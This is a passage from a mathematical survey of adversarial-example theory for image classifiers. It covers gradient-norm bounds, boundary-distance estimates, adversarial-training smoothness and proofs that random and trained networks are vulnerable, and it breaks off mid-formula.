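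Experiments by Zhang and colleagues fit the different roles of the surrogate and target networks in the theorem. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, adversarial examples from ordinarily trained surrogates fooled a ResNet50 target 79.9% of the time. Training the surrogates with a penalty on the input-gradient norm raised this to 96.0%. A smaller surrogate gradient therefore doesn't prevent transfer, and in the theorem it can even improve the bound. However, the penalty also reduces curvature, and Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gain to that reduction. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

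### Estimating the distance to the boundary

DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so the perturbation it finds may not be the shortest. In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) study a simpler search whose error they can bound. They start from an input with f(x) > 0, move in a straight line along −∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, and use the distance t at which f first reaches zero to estimate the true distance d to the boundary. With more than two classes, one of their strategies treats each rival class as a separate two-class problem.

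Brau and colleagues show that they can bound the error of t within some radius σ of the boundary, and they express the regularity that this requires through the first and second derivatives of the classifier. The curvature argument from the previous section gives a version with explicit constants. Let g = ‖∇f(x)‖ and q = 2Lf(x)/g². Along the search line, the margin after a distance s is at most f(x) − gs + Ls²/2. In any direction it is at least f(x) − gs − Ls²/2. Comparing the first zeros of these two quadratics gives, for q ≤ 1,

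d ≤ t ≤ d × (1 − √(1 − q)) / (√(1 + q) − 1).

With a margin of 0.3, g = 2 and L = 4, q is 0.6 and the search overestimates the distance by at most 39%. At q = 1, the estimate can be up to 2.41 times the true distance. Because q is proportional to 1/g², halving the gradient norm in this example raises q to 2.4, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The formula also shows why the result holds near the boundary. If g stays above some positive number as x approaches the boundary, q tends to zero with the margin and the estimate becomes exact. This can fail if the gradient vanishes on the boundary. For example, if the margin equals the square of the distance to the boundary, then L = 2 and q = 1 at every distance, so the bound does not improve as x approaches the boundary.

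This result requires the margin gradient. As with the distance theorem, a nonlinear rescaling of the score can weaken the guarantee even though the search returns the same t.

Some attackers see only the predicted label and have to estimate the gradient's direction from it. HopSkipJump, an attack of this type, does so at points on the boundary by adding small random vectors and recording which label each one produces. A short calculation shows where the gradient norm enters. At a boundary point z, a probe of length s in a unit direction u changes the margin by s∇f(z) · u, with an error of at most Ls²/2. The label therefore reveals the sign of ∇f(z) · u whenever

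|∇f(z) · u| > Ls/2.

In d dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/√d along any fixed direction. Most probes are therefore informative only if the probe length s is small compared with 2‖∇f(z)‖/(L√d), which is 0.036 for MNIST with a gradient norm of 2 and L = 4. As the gradient norm at the boundary tends to zero, the probes must shrink in proportion. The network's confidence at the original image does not affect this condition, because the margin at z is zero, and for two classes the loss gradient there is half the margin gradient.

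### How adversarial training depends on the worst-case input

Adversarial training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss at the worst-case input x′(θ). Gradient descent works best when the weight gradient of this objective changes slowly as θ changes. Changing θ affects this gradient both directly and by moving x′. In *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) therefore ask how fast x′ moves as θ changes.

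For a linear two-class model with score θ · x and label y = ±1, the worst-case input under an ℓ₂ limit is x′(θ) = x − εyθ/‖θ‖. If all weight vectors under consideration have norm at least θ_min, then

‖x′(θ₁) − x′(θ₂)‖ ≤ (ε/θ_min) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.

Kanai and colleagues prove this by computing the derivative of x′. A geometric proof is shorter. If a weight vector θ has norm at least θ_min, the nearest point to it in the ball of radius θ_min around the origin is θ_min θ/‖θ‖. Projecting two points onto a ball never moves them further apart, so the projections of θ₁ and θ₂ are at most ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ apart, and multiplying by ε/θ_min gives the result.

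The margin of this model is yθ · x, so its gradient with respect to the input has norm ‖θ‖, which is at least θ_min. Unlike the earlier bounds, which hold across inputs of a fixed network, this one holds across weight vectors. With this bound, the weight gradient of the adversarial loss is Lipschitz with constant C₁ + εC₂/θ_min, where C₁ and C₂ limit how fast the weight gradient of the ordinary loss changes with the weights and with the input, respectively.

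The dependence on θ_min cannot be removed, because two opposite weight vectors of length θ_min attain the bound exactly. They are 2θ_min apart, and their worst-case inputs are 2ε apart. The adversarial loss for this model is log(1 + exp(−yθ · x + ε‖θ‖)), and the term ε‖θ‖ has a kink at θ = 0.

Kanai and colleagues point out that gradient descent is effective if the initial adversarial loss ℓ₀ is below log 2, its value at θ = 0. This condition also gives an explicit θ_min. If C limits how fast the adversarial loss changes with the weights, and the loss never rises above ℓ₀ during training, then ‖θ‖ ≥ (log 2 − ℓ₀)/C throughout. With ℓ₀ = 0.5 and C = 10, θ_min is about 0.019. So in the linear case, successful training guarantees a lower bound on the norm of the margin gradient, although a small one.

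Under an ℓ∞ limit, the worst-case input is x − εy sign(θ). It jumps by 2ε in any coordinate whose weight changes sign, however large the other weights are, so a lower bound on ‖θ‖ is not enough to prevent these jumps.

### Deep networks and the bordered Hessian

Deep networks have no formula for the worst-case input, so Kanai and colleagues use the implicit function theorem, which shows that the solution of an equation moves smoothly with its parameters if a certain matrix is invertible. If the worst-case input lies strictly inside the allowed ball, the loss gradient there is zero, and the matrix is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. The result then requires every eigenvalue of the Hessian to be at most −c for some positive c. This condition makes the Hessian invertible, so the result holds in this case even though the gradient is zero.

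If the worst-case input lies on the edge of an ℓ₂ ball, they use a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint and assume that the bordered Hessian is invertible, with all singular values at least c. They conclude that x′ is locally Lipschitz in θ with constant C₂/c. Their statement doesn't mention a gradient norm, but μ contains one. Let n = (x′ − x)/ε be the unit vector from the original input to the worst-case input. At the maximum,

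∇ℓ(x′) = μn,

and taking norms on both sides gives μ = ‖∇ℓ(x′)‖. In their fixed-point analysis of adversarial attacks, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, derive the general version: under an ℓ_p limit, the multiplier is the dual norm of the loss gradient.

With H for the Hessian of the loss at x′, the bordered Hessian is

[ 0   nᵀ ]
[ n   H − (μ/ε)(I − nnᵀ) ].

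The border fixes the direction n, so the matrix is invertible exactly when its lower-right block is invertible on the directions perpendicular to n. On those directions the block equals H minus (μ/ε) times the identity. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of H restricted to them, a sufficient condition is

‖∇ℓ(x′)‖ > ελ.

The constraint forces x′ to stay on the sphere as the weights change, so x′ can only move perpendicular to n. Solving for that movement gives a local Lipschitz constant of at most

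εC₂ / (‖∇ℓ(x′)‖ − ελ).

For ε = 0.5 and λ = 2, the bound is 0.25C₂ at a gradient norm of 3 and 5C₂ at a norm of 1.1, and the guarantee fails at a norm of 1. This bound is more informative than C₂/c when the gradient is large, because the border keeps c at or below 1 regardless of the gradient norm.

The linear model shows that the formula's apparent need for a large loss gradient is partly an artefact of using a fixed C₂. In that model, confidence multiplies the loss gradient and the relevant mixed derivative of the loss by the same factor, which cancels. λ is zero, and the exact constant is ε/‖θ‖, as before. So a small margin gradient makes the worst-case input unstable, but a saturated loss gradient alone does not.

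Kanai and colleagues argue that flattening the loss with respect to the input can make adversarial training less smooth, because it makes c smaller. This follows from their result when the worst-case input is inside the ball. When it is on the edge, the problem arises if the gradient norm falls along with the curvature. If only the curvature falls, the block tends to −μ/ε times the identity and stays invertible.

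They also list several limits of the analysis. A deep network's loss can have several local maxima, and the worst-case input may jump from one to another as the weights change. PGD may not find a maximum. The argument needs twice-differentiable functions, so it does not cover the ℓ∞ norm or ReLU networks at their kinks.

### One-step attacks in fast adversarial training

Running many PGD steps for every training batch is expensive, so fast adversarial training often uses a single step. It can end in catastrophic overfitting, where the network resists one-step attacks but fails against attacks with several steps. Mehouachi and Jabari assume that the loss is convex in the allowed ball, so that its maximum lies on the edge. Under an ℓ₂ limit, the best perturbation δ* then solves

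δ = F(δ), where F(δ) = ε∇ℓ(x + δ)/‖∇ℓ(x + δ)‖.

Starting from δ = 0, one application of F is the usual one-step ℓ₂ attack. Repeating it converges to δ* if

K = 2ε‖∇²ℓ‖/‖∇ℓ(x)‖ < 1,

where ‖∇²ℓ‖ is the largest norm of the Hessian in the ball. When K < 1, the gradient keeps at least half its initial norm everywhere in the ball, by the same curvature argument as in the previous section. An inequality for unit vectors then shows that each application of F multiplies the distance to δ* by at most K/(2 − K).

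If the gradient norm is 2, the Hessian norm is 4 and ε = 0.1, then K = 0.4, and a single step lands within a quarter of ε of the best perturbation. If the gradient norm is only 0.5, K is 1.6 and the theorem does not apply. The condition K < 1 also ensures that the bordered Hessian at δ* is invertible, because it forces the gradient norm there to exceed ε‖∇²ℓ‖.

K contains the loss gradient, but saturation does not make K very large. In the two-class example with a margin of 10, K is only 0.49 for ε = 0.1, because the Hessian shrinks along with the gradient. K becomes large when the margin's gradient shrinks but its curvature does not.

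For ℓ_p limits with p > 2, Mehouachi and Jabari need the stronger condition that every coordinate of the gradient stays above some m > 0 in absolute value over the whole edge of the ball. Part of their constant scales as m^(q−3), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so it diverges at a rate between 1/m and 1/m² as m approaches 0. The condition therefore fails if even one pixel's derivative passes through zero, however large the gradient norm is. Their algorithm avoids this problem by adding a small constant to the absolute value of each derivative.

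When one-step ℓ∞ training collapsed on CIFAR-10 in Mehouachi and Jabari's experiments, the gradient norm rose, so the experiments don't suggest that small gradients cause catastrophic overfitting. The gradient also became concentrated in fewer coordinates, which they consider the main cause. They tested a method that lowers p when this happens. On ImageNet with ε = 6/255, it kept 19.79% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 0.08% for FGSM training. This supports their explanation but doesn't directly test the condition K < 1, because the Hessian can rise faster than the gradient norm.

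## Proofs for networks with random weights

A network's weights are random before training, and for such networks theorists can prove the gradient-norm lower bound instead of assuming it. In the theorems below, the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero, scaled to keep signals roughly the same size from layer to layer. The networks have no bias terms and a single output f(x), whose sign is the label. As before, x is an input with f(x) > 0.

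### Why the distance is ‖x‖/√d

A linear classifier f(x) = w · x with d random weights of variance 1/d has gradient w everywhere, and the length of w is close to 1. The score adds up d terms with random signs, so its typical size is only ‖x‖/√d, and the margin ratio is about the same. For an MNIST image rescaled to length 28, the boundary is typically about 1 away. The boundary passes close to x because it goes through the origin and, in a high-dimensional space, a random w is nearly perpendicular to x.

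Daniely and Mehalel point out that no attack on a random linear classifier can succeed with a perturbation much smaller than ‖x‖/√d, so theorists treat that size as the target. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker in this example needs to change each pixel by only about 0.045, because the ℓ₁ norm of w grows like √d.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) shows that the calculation carries over to random ReLU networks. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x) · x. A unit's weights are as likely to be w as −w, so at a fixed x each unit is on with probability 1/2. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the gradient has the same distribution as if the units were on or off independently of each other and of the weights, which makes its direction uniformly random. Unless the gradient is zero, the margin ratio at a fixed x therefore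 has exactly the same distribution as for a random linear classifier, whatever the network's depth and widths. Its median is about 0.67‖x‖/√d.

So the estimate at x is the easy part, and most of the work in these proofs goes into showing that the output keeps falling as the attacker moves away from x.

### Three lemmas for convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of an image. Daniely and Mehalel study networks with t such layers, followed by a fully connected layer that produces the output. They fix an input whose coordinates are at most 1 in absolute value, draw the weights, and prove that each of these statements holds with high probability:

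- |f(x)| ≤ a.
- ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ C.
- ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ C/3 for every u within distance 2a/C of x.

The constants a and C depend on the depth and the activation function, but not on the size of the image.

By the triangle inequality, the gradient norm is at least C − C/3 = 2C/3 throughout the ball. This is a local bound with β = 2C/3 and r = 2a/C. An attacker who follows the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the output by at least

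(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3.

The output started at a or less, so it ends at −a/3 or less, and the label flips. The distance theorem gives a slightly shorter distance, 3a/(2C).

A single straight step of length 2a/‖∇f(x)‖, which is at most 2a/C, is also enough. Along the step, the gradient differs from ∇f(x) by at most ‖∇f(x)‖/3, so the output falls at least two thirds as fast as it does at the start. The total fall is again at least 4a/3.

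### How the gradient gets through each layer

By the chain rule, the gradient is the product of the last layer's weight vector and two matrices for each convolutional layer. One matrix holds the layer's weights, and the other is diagonal and holds the slope σ′ of the activation function σ at each unit's current input. The gradient would be close to zero if these matrices together shrank every vector to almost nothing, but Daniely and Mehalel show that a layer is unlikely to shrink any given vector v by much.

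A unit with weights w and incoming signal h adds σ′(w · h)² (w · v)² to the squared length of the result. Since w · v is Gaussian, its square is at least its average value with probability above 0.3. The slope could still be zero, and the activation condition deals with this possibility:

σ′(r)² + σ′(−r)² ≥ 2c² for every r.

At least one of the two slopes is then c or more in absolute value. Swapping w for −w leaves (w · v)² unchanged and exchanges the slopes, so the unit gets the larger slope with probability at least one half. Both events happen together with probability at least 0.15. With many units, at least a tenth of them almost certainly contribute, and the layer keeps at least 0.1c² of the vector's squared length, apart from a factor for the change in the number of channels. (A channel is one of the numbers that a layer stores at each position, such as the three colour values of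 a pixel.)

The condition allows a unit to be flat on one side of zero but not on both. Smooth versions of ReLU satisfy it, but tanh does not, because its slope tends to zero in both directions. ReLU itself satisfies the inequality away from its kink, but the theorem excludes it because the proof requires two continuous derivatives. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result extends to ReLU.

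Over t layers the guaranteed fraction is (0.1c²)ᵗ. Averaging over random vectors v with entries ±1 turns this into a bound on the whole matrix product, and the random weights of the last layer then give, with probability close to 0.99,

‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 0.0001 (0.1c²)ᵗ / (2e).

The gradient is stable when the image is large. When the input moves by a bounded distance, the slopes in each layer change by a vector of bounded length. The chain rule multiplies this vector, entry by entry, by the signals backpropagated from the output. With N units in the last convolutional layer, each signal is at most of order √(log N / N), so the change in the gradient tends to zero as the image grows. The proof also requires an upper bound on how far a random convolution can stretch a vector. Daniely and Mehalel obtain it with a Fourier decomposition, which splits the large convolution matrix into small blocks that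 can be bounded separately.

The theorem's constants are far too loose for a network of ordinary size. With three layers and the softplus function log(1 + eʳ), shifted to pass through zero, the slope lies between 0 and 1, and c = 1/2. Then a = 10 and C is about 0.000017, so the guaranteed distance 2a/C is about 1.2 million. An image with coordinates of size 1 would need more than a trillion coordinates for its length to exceed that distance. The failure probability of the gradient bound also includes a term that, for 784 positions and three layers, falls to 0.01 only when every layer has about 2,600 channels. The input counts as a layer, and a colour photograph has only three channels. The theorem describes how vulnerability scales in very large networks, but it gives no usable number for a particular network.

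### From narrow ReLU networks to convolutions

These results began with Daniely and Schacham's *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues removed the restriction to narrow layers for two-layer networks in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), and Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to deeper networks. Montanari and Wu dropped the upper limit on width in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* (2023). Daniely gave the first proof for convolutional networks in *Existence of adversarial examples for random convolutional networks via isoperimetric inequalities on so(d)* (2025), but his proof doesn't show how to find the adversarial examples.

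| Work | Architecture | Width and activation | Size of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, constant depth | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before; ReLU | ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Fully connected, two layers | Up to exp(d^0.24) for ReLU; any subexponential width for smooth activations | Order of ‖x‖/√d |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, constant depth | Smallest width at least a power of the logarithm of the largest; ReLU | Order of ‖x‖/√d |
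| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, two or more layers | Any width that grows with d; for two layers, almost any continuous, non-constant activation | ‖x‖/√d times a factor that may grow as slowly as one likes |
| Daniely (2025) | Convolutional | No restriction on width | Larger than ‖x‖/√d |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, constant depth | Limited growth in channels from layer to layer; smooth activation with the slope condition | Order of ‖x‖/√d |

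Daniely and Schacham prove a lower bound on the gradient norm near an input x without showing that the gradient is stable. They call a matrix c-surjective if the image of the unit ball under it contains a ball of radius c. When layers narrow sharply, a random weight matrix is c-surjective for some constant c even after most of its columns are deleted. At x, a constant fraction of the units in each layer have inputs well above zero, and moving x by a distance of order √(log d) switches off only about log d of them. The columns for active units therefore still form a c-surjective matrix in every layer. With t weight matrices, the gradient norm is at least cᵗ throughout a ball of that radius around x, although the gradient's direction may change.

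For networks without narrowing layers, Bartlett and colleagues rely on near-linearity. They show that, with ℓ hidden layers, the gradient norm at x is at least 1/2^(ℓ+1) with high probability, and that the gradient changes by a vanishing amount within a large ball around x. Their width condition is again asymptotic. The proof requires the smallest width to exceed, up to constants, the logarithm of the largest width, with that logarithm raised to the power 240ℓ. For one hidden layer and a largest width of 1,000, this bound is about 10²⁰¹.

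They also prove that some limit on depth is necessary. With at least d³ layers of suitable width, the output is nearly constant over the unit sphere with probability at least 0.9, so its sign is the same for every input and there are no adversarial examples. For d = 784 this means more than 480 million layers. The gradient does not vanish relative to the output in such a network. Because f(x) = ∇f(x) · x, every ReLU network without biases satisfies

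‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ |f(x)| / ‖x‖

wherever the gradient exists. But this bound only puts the margin ratio at ‖x‖ or less, which is weaker than the target by a factor of √d. In the very deep network, shrinking the image towards zero lowers the output without ever changing its sign.

Montanari and Wu compute the joint distribution of the network's output at x and after one gradient step, so they need approximate linearity only along a single line, not throughout the ball. If W is the first-layer weight matrix, Wx determines W only in the direction of x, and the rest of W remains random and independent of Wx. For a wide two-layer ReLU network and an input of length √d, their formula gives a gradient norm near √(1/2), or about 0.71. This bound is pointwise, and their theorem shows that an attacker can succeed without a local bound.

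### One input or every input

All these theorems fix the input and then draw the weights, so the probability is over the weights. Daniely and Schacham show how to extend such a result to many inputs by averaging the failure probability over any data distribution and applying Markov's inequality. For example, if an attack fails with probability at most 0.05 at each input, as in the theorem of Daniely and Mehalel, then with probability at least 0.8 over the weights it fails on at most a quarter of the data. The same argument gives the probabilistic bound on the gradient norm. The argument requires a data distribution that does not depend on the weights.

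Dohmatob and colleagues make the stronger claim that, in random ReLU networks of fixed depth, the infimum of ‖∇f(x)‖ over all inputs is above a positive constant with high probability. They cite Daniely and Schacham, Bubeck and colleagues, and Bartlett and colleagues for this claim, and derive it in their appendix from two lemmas of Bartlett and colleagues.

The lemmas don't support the claim for every input. One bounds the gradient norm at a fixed x, and the other bounds the change in the gradient within a ball around x. Extending these bounds to every input would require covering the sphere of radius √d with such balls and adding up the failure probabilities. The number of balls grows faster than eᵈ, but the width condition doesn't allow failure probabilities close to e⁻ᵈ, so the sum is far above 1.

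The claim is also false for many of these networks. Suppose the first hidden layer has no more units than the input has coordinates, as in the networks of Daniely and Schacham. Its random weight matrix W then has full rank with probability 1, so some x makes every coordinate of Wx negative. Every unit in the first layer is off at x and at all nearby inputs, so the output is zero there and the gradient at x is zero.

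The claim still fails when restricted to inputs with f(x) > 0. For any hidden unit with weights w₁ and a positive output weight a₁, a two-layer network of this kind has an input x that activates only that unit. The gradient there is a₁w₁, with a norm of about a₁. With 100 hidden units, the smallest positive output weight is typically around 0.002, and it tends to zero as the layer widens. A small a₁ shrinks the gradient without moving the boundary further away, because the output a₁(w₁ · x) shrinks in proportion and a₁ cancels from the margin ratio.

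The error has limited consequences because the subspace theorem of Dohmatob and colleagues needs large, stable gradients only around most inputs, and the fixed-input lemmas provide these when all the weights are random and independent of the data. However, Dohmatob and colleagues also apply their result to networks with a trained output layer, whereas Bartlett and colleagues assume that the output weights are random too.

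Daniely and Mehalel remark in a footnote that the gradient norm is bounded below at all inputs at once under the stronger condition that the activation's slope never falls below a positive constant s. Their Fourier argument also gives a lower limit on the singular values of each convolution, about 0.05 with their constants. Each layer therefore shrinks the backpropagated signal to no less than about 0.05s of its length. This factor does not depend on the input, so any draw of the weights that satisfies the singular-value limit gives the bound at every input.

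For three layers and s = 0.1, the bound guarantees only that the gradient norm is at least about 10⁻⁷. The proof also assumes that each layer has at most 1/20,000 as many channels as the one before. A smoothed leaky ReLU, which keeps a small positive slope for negative inputs, meets the slope condition, but ReLU and softplus do not. Because the bound is uniform, a network that satisfies it cannot have a bounded decision region.

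With other activations, the size of the input also matters. Montanari and Wu give the example of an activation that is zero below 1 and rises linearly above it. If ‖x‖ is much smaller than √d, then with high probability every hidden unit receives an input below 1, so small perturbations don't change the network's output.

### Random weights and trained weights

These proofs require the input to be independent of the weights, and training removes that independence because it uses the data to set the weights. At a training image, a unit is no longer equally likely to be on or off, and the gradient no longer has to be nearly perpendicular to the image. Training also raises the margin. If a two-layer ReLU network kept its initial gradient norm of 0.71 but reached a margin of 10, its margin ratio would rise from typically about 1 to 14, which is half the length of the rescaled MNIST image.

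In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 units in each hidden layer, to tell even digits from odd ones on MNIST images of Euclidean norm 28. For most of 1,000 sampled images, gradient descent on the input found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units. That is close to the predicted scale of 1, although the hidden layers do not narrow as the theorem requires. The experiment did not measure gradient norms.

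Bartlett and colleagues do not settle whether randomly initialized networks stay nearly linear after training. Some of the argument may still hold in the lazy regime, where the weights hardly move. In general, though, the theorems hold for all but a small fraction of possible weights, and they don't rule out training ending in that fraction.

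## Proofs for networks after training

To prove something about trained weights, theorists have to restrict how far the weights move, which directions the data occupy, or which solution training ends in. Nearly all of their theorems concern two-layer networks,

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁ · x) + … + a_mσ(w_m · x),

where m is the number of hidden units, σ is the activation function, the w_i are the first-layer weight vectors and the sign of f(x) is the label.

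### When the weights barely move

Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, study ReLU networks in the lazy regime. Inputs have length 1, the output weights are fixed at ±1/√m, and each w_i starts as a Gaussian vector of length about √d. A network is lazy if every w_i stays within C₀/√m of its starting point, for some constant C₀. For a fixed input x, with high probability over the starting weights, a single gradient step of order 1/√d flips the decision of every lazy network. The result therefore holds for any training data and algorithm, including adversarial training, as long as the weights stay within this limit.

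The proof has the same three parts as the proofs for random networks. The output at x is bounded, the gradient norm is at least √d/4, and the gradient changes by a vanishing fraction of that over the step.

The gradient at x is the sum of a_i w_i over the active units, so small weight movements can change it in only two ways:

- The weights of active units move. Each term changes by at most C₀/m, and there are at most m terms, so the total change is at most C₀.
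- Units switch on or off. A unit can switch only if w_i · x started within C₀/√m of zero. Since w_i · x starts as a standard Gaussian number, only about 0.8C₀√m of the m units qualify. Even if training picks the worst subset of n such units, they change the gradient by at most about (n + √(nd))/√m. For n = C₀√m this is C₀ + √(C₀d)/m^(1/4).

Both changes are small compared with √d when d and m are large. The output also changes by at most C₀, so a lazy network cannot become robust at x by building a large margin there.

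The theorem requires a width between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to constants, where d is the number of input coordinates. With those constants set to 1, the lower limit for MNIST is 8.8 million hidden units and the upper limit is 141, so no width satisfies both. The lower limit exceeds the upper limit until d reaches about three million, where the network would need more than 10¹⁵ hidden units.

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply for perturbations of size about 1/√d, as predicted. Robust accuracy rose when they let the weights move further from their starting point. The vulnerability they prove may therefore be partly due to lazy training, in which the weights stay close to where they started, and networks that learn more may be less vulnerable.

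### Directions that the data never use

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, do not limit how far the weights move, but they require all inputs to lie in a linear subspace of dimension d − u, where d is the input dimension. Gradient descent trains only the first layer.

At a training input x_j, the gradient of the loss with respect to w_i is a multiple of x_j. Every update to w_i therefore lies in the data subspace, and the component of w_i orthogonal to the subspace keeps its random initial value. In the simplest case, a pixel is black in every training image. Its weights are multiplied by zero throughout training, so training never changes them, but they affect the output if an attacker brightens the pixel.

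These leftover components also restore the independence that training otherwise destroys. They have no effect on the output at any training input, so nothing that training does depends on them. In particular, they don't influence which units are active at an input x in the subspace. If k units are active, the off-subspace part of the gradient is a sum of k independent Gaussian vectors. With starting weights of variance 1/d and output weights of ±1/√m, its squared length is about (k/m)(u/d). The theorem guarantees half of this: with probability at least 1 − e^(−u/16), the off-subspace part of the gradient has norm at least

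√(ku / (2md)).

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi report that 153 directions account for 95% of the variance of MNIST. If the images lay exactly in the span of those directions, u would be 631, and with half the units active the bound would be 0.45. The remaining 5% of the variance lies outside that span, so the assumption fails and training can slightly change the weights in the other directions. The bound also shrinks if training switches off most units at x, and it is zero if none are active.

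The argument works only if every pixel has a separate weight. In a convolutional layer, the weight that multiplies a black border pixel also multiplies pixels elsewhere in the image, so training does change it.

Because this bound is only pointwise, the paper has a separate theorem on flipping the label. That theorem requires u ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which for the MNIST example allows at most three hidden units. The attacker combines the off-subspace components of all m units, adding those with negative output weights and subtracting those with positive ones. When u is much larger than m, these components are nearly orthogonal, so the perturbation raises the input of every unit with a negative output weight without raising that of any unit with a positive one. The same direction works for every network input with a positive output, and its reverse works for the rest. Following the gradient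 instead might switch on inactive units that push the output back up, because the gradient involves only the active ones.

The perturbation has length at most 8√2 f(x)(m/k′)√(d/u), where k′ counts the active units with negative output weights. For three hidden units with k′ = 1 and a margin of 1, the bound is 38, which exceeds the length of an MNIST image rescaled to length 28. As with the random-weight theorems, the bound is too loose to be useful for a network of this size.

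The off-subspace gradient is easy to shrink because it depends on the starting weights. If the starting weights have standard deviation b instead of 1/√d, the off-subspace gradient is at most b√(2ku/m), so halving b halves this bound. A penalty on the squared weights also shrinks the unused components, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, they shrink by a factor of 40 in about 74,000 steps.

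Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi tested how initialization affects three-layer networks, using MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. Dividing the initial first-layer weights by a constant increased the distance to the boundary for off-subspace and unrestricted attacks. It made almost no difference to attacks within the data subspace, as the theory predicts.

### MALT and gradient stability

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) studies gradient stability in the same setting. MALT is a method for choosing which wrong classes to attack. Like DeepFool, it compares the margin ratios of the rival classes, but only once, at the original image. It considers the 100 highest-scoring classes and attacks the nine with the smallest ratios. The method works well only if the gradient changes little between the image and the decision boundary.

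Their theorems replace ReLU with an activation whose slope changes at a rate of at most L and is always at least some s > 0, the same condition that Daniely and Mehalel need for a bound at every input. The off-subspace part of the gradient at x then has norm at least about

s√(u/d).

The published theorem omits the factor √(u/d), which makes it wrong when u is small. For example, with one unused dimension and a linear activation of slope 1, the off-subspace part is one random number of typical size 1/√d. The omission does not invalidate the paper's main corollary, which assumes that u is a fixed fraction of d.

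The second theorem says that if the input moves a distance R away from the subspace, the off-subspace gradient changes by at most

20LR(√(log(m/δ)/u) + log(1/δ)/m)

with probability at least 1 − δ. If R grows more slowly than √d, this is a vanishing fraction of the gradient. When the margin is also bounded, one step along the off-subspace gradient is enough to flip the label, by the same argument as for random networks. No condition requires fewer hidden units than unused dimensions.

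The proof of the second theorem has a gap for very wide networks. It uses a concentration inequality for sums of terms with mean zero, but training can correlate the sign of a unit's output weight with the activation's curvature at that unit, which gives the terms a shared nonzero mean. This adds up to about LR√m/d to the change, which is a problem only when m is much larger than d. The constants are also loose. For MNIST with u = 631, 1,000 hidden units, δ = 0.05 and an activation whose slope rises smoothly from 0.1 to 1, the two theorems together rule out a zero gradient only within a distance of about 0.14.

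The paper's appendix explains why the slope needs a lower limit. After training, the weights depend on the data in ways that the proof doesn't control, so the slope could be close to zero at every unit for a given x. The bound for ReLU networks uses the number of active units, k, instead of this limit.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir also measured gradient stability in two publicly available robust classifiers, one for CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and one for ImageNet. They moved each test image in 100 steps to an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 or 4/255 and divided the change in the gradient by the gradient's initial norm. This ratio stayed very small in random directions. It was larger along the gradient, where its average was nearly the same for both classifiers, although ImageNet inputs have about 49 times as many coordinates.

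They interpret this as evidence of near-linearity, but their definition requires the ratio to tend to zero as the dimension grows, and a ratio that stays constant doesn't show that. The two classifiers also differ in architecture, data and perturbation size. Both were built to be robust, so the result may not hold for ordinary networks.

The attack's results give indirect support. MALT reduced the ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 59.84%, compared with 59.90% for AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. MALT was also about five times faster. The margin ratio at the original image therefore predicts fairly well which class is easiest to reach.

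### The solution that gradient flow prefers

Other proofs look at where training ends up. They start from a theorem that Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of it. Suppose that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, minimizes the logistic or exponential loss and at some point classifies every training example correctly with a low enough loss. The weights then grow without limit, while their direction converges to a KKT point of this problem:

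minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example.

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum, although it may not be one. At such a point, each first-layer weight vector is a combination of training inputs:

w_j = a_j Σ_i λ_i y_i σ′_ij x_i.

Here σ′_ij is the slope of unit j at example i, and λ_i ≥ 0 is zero unless example i has a margin of exactly 1.

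Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) use this formula in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* to object to the subspace result. If all the training inputs lie in a subspace, the w_j also lie in it at convergence. The vulnerability that Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi prove therefore comes from large starting weights and stopping training early.

The objection is correct in the limit, but the gradient bound always holds. The unused components keep their size while the others grow, so the margin rises and the boundary is further away for the same gradient norm. At a fixed step size, saturation makes the margin grow only logarithmically with training time, so raising it from 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as long as reaching 10 did.

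Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that the limit itself can be vulnerable. They consider two-layer ReLU networks with biases and n training inputs of length √d that are nearly orthogonal:

n ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)),

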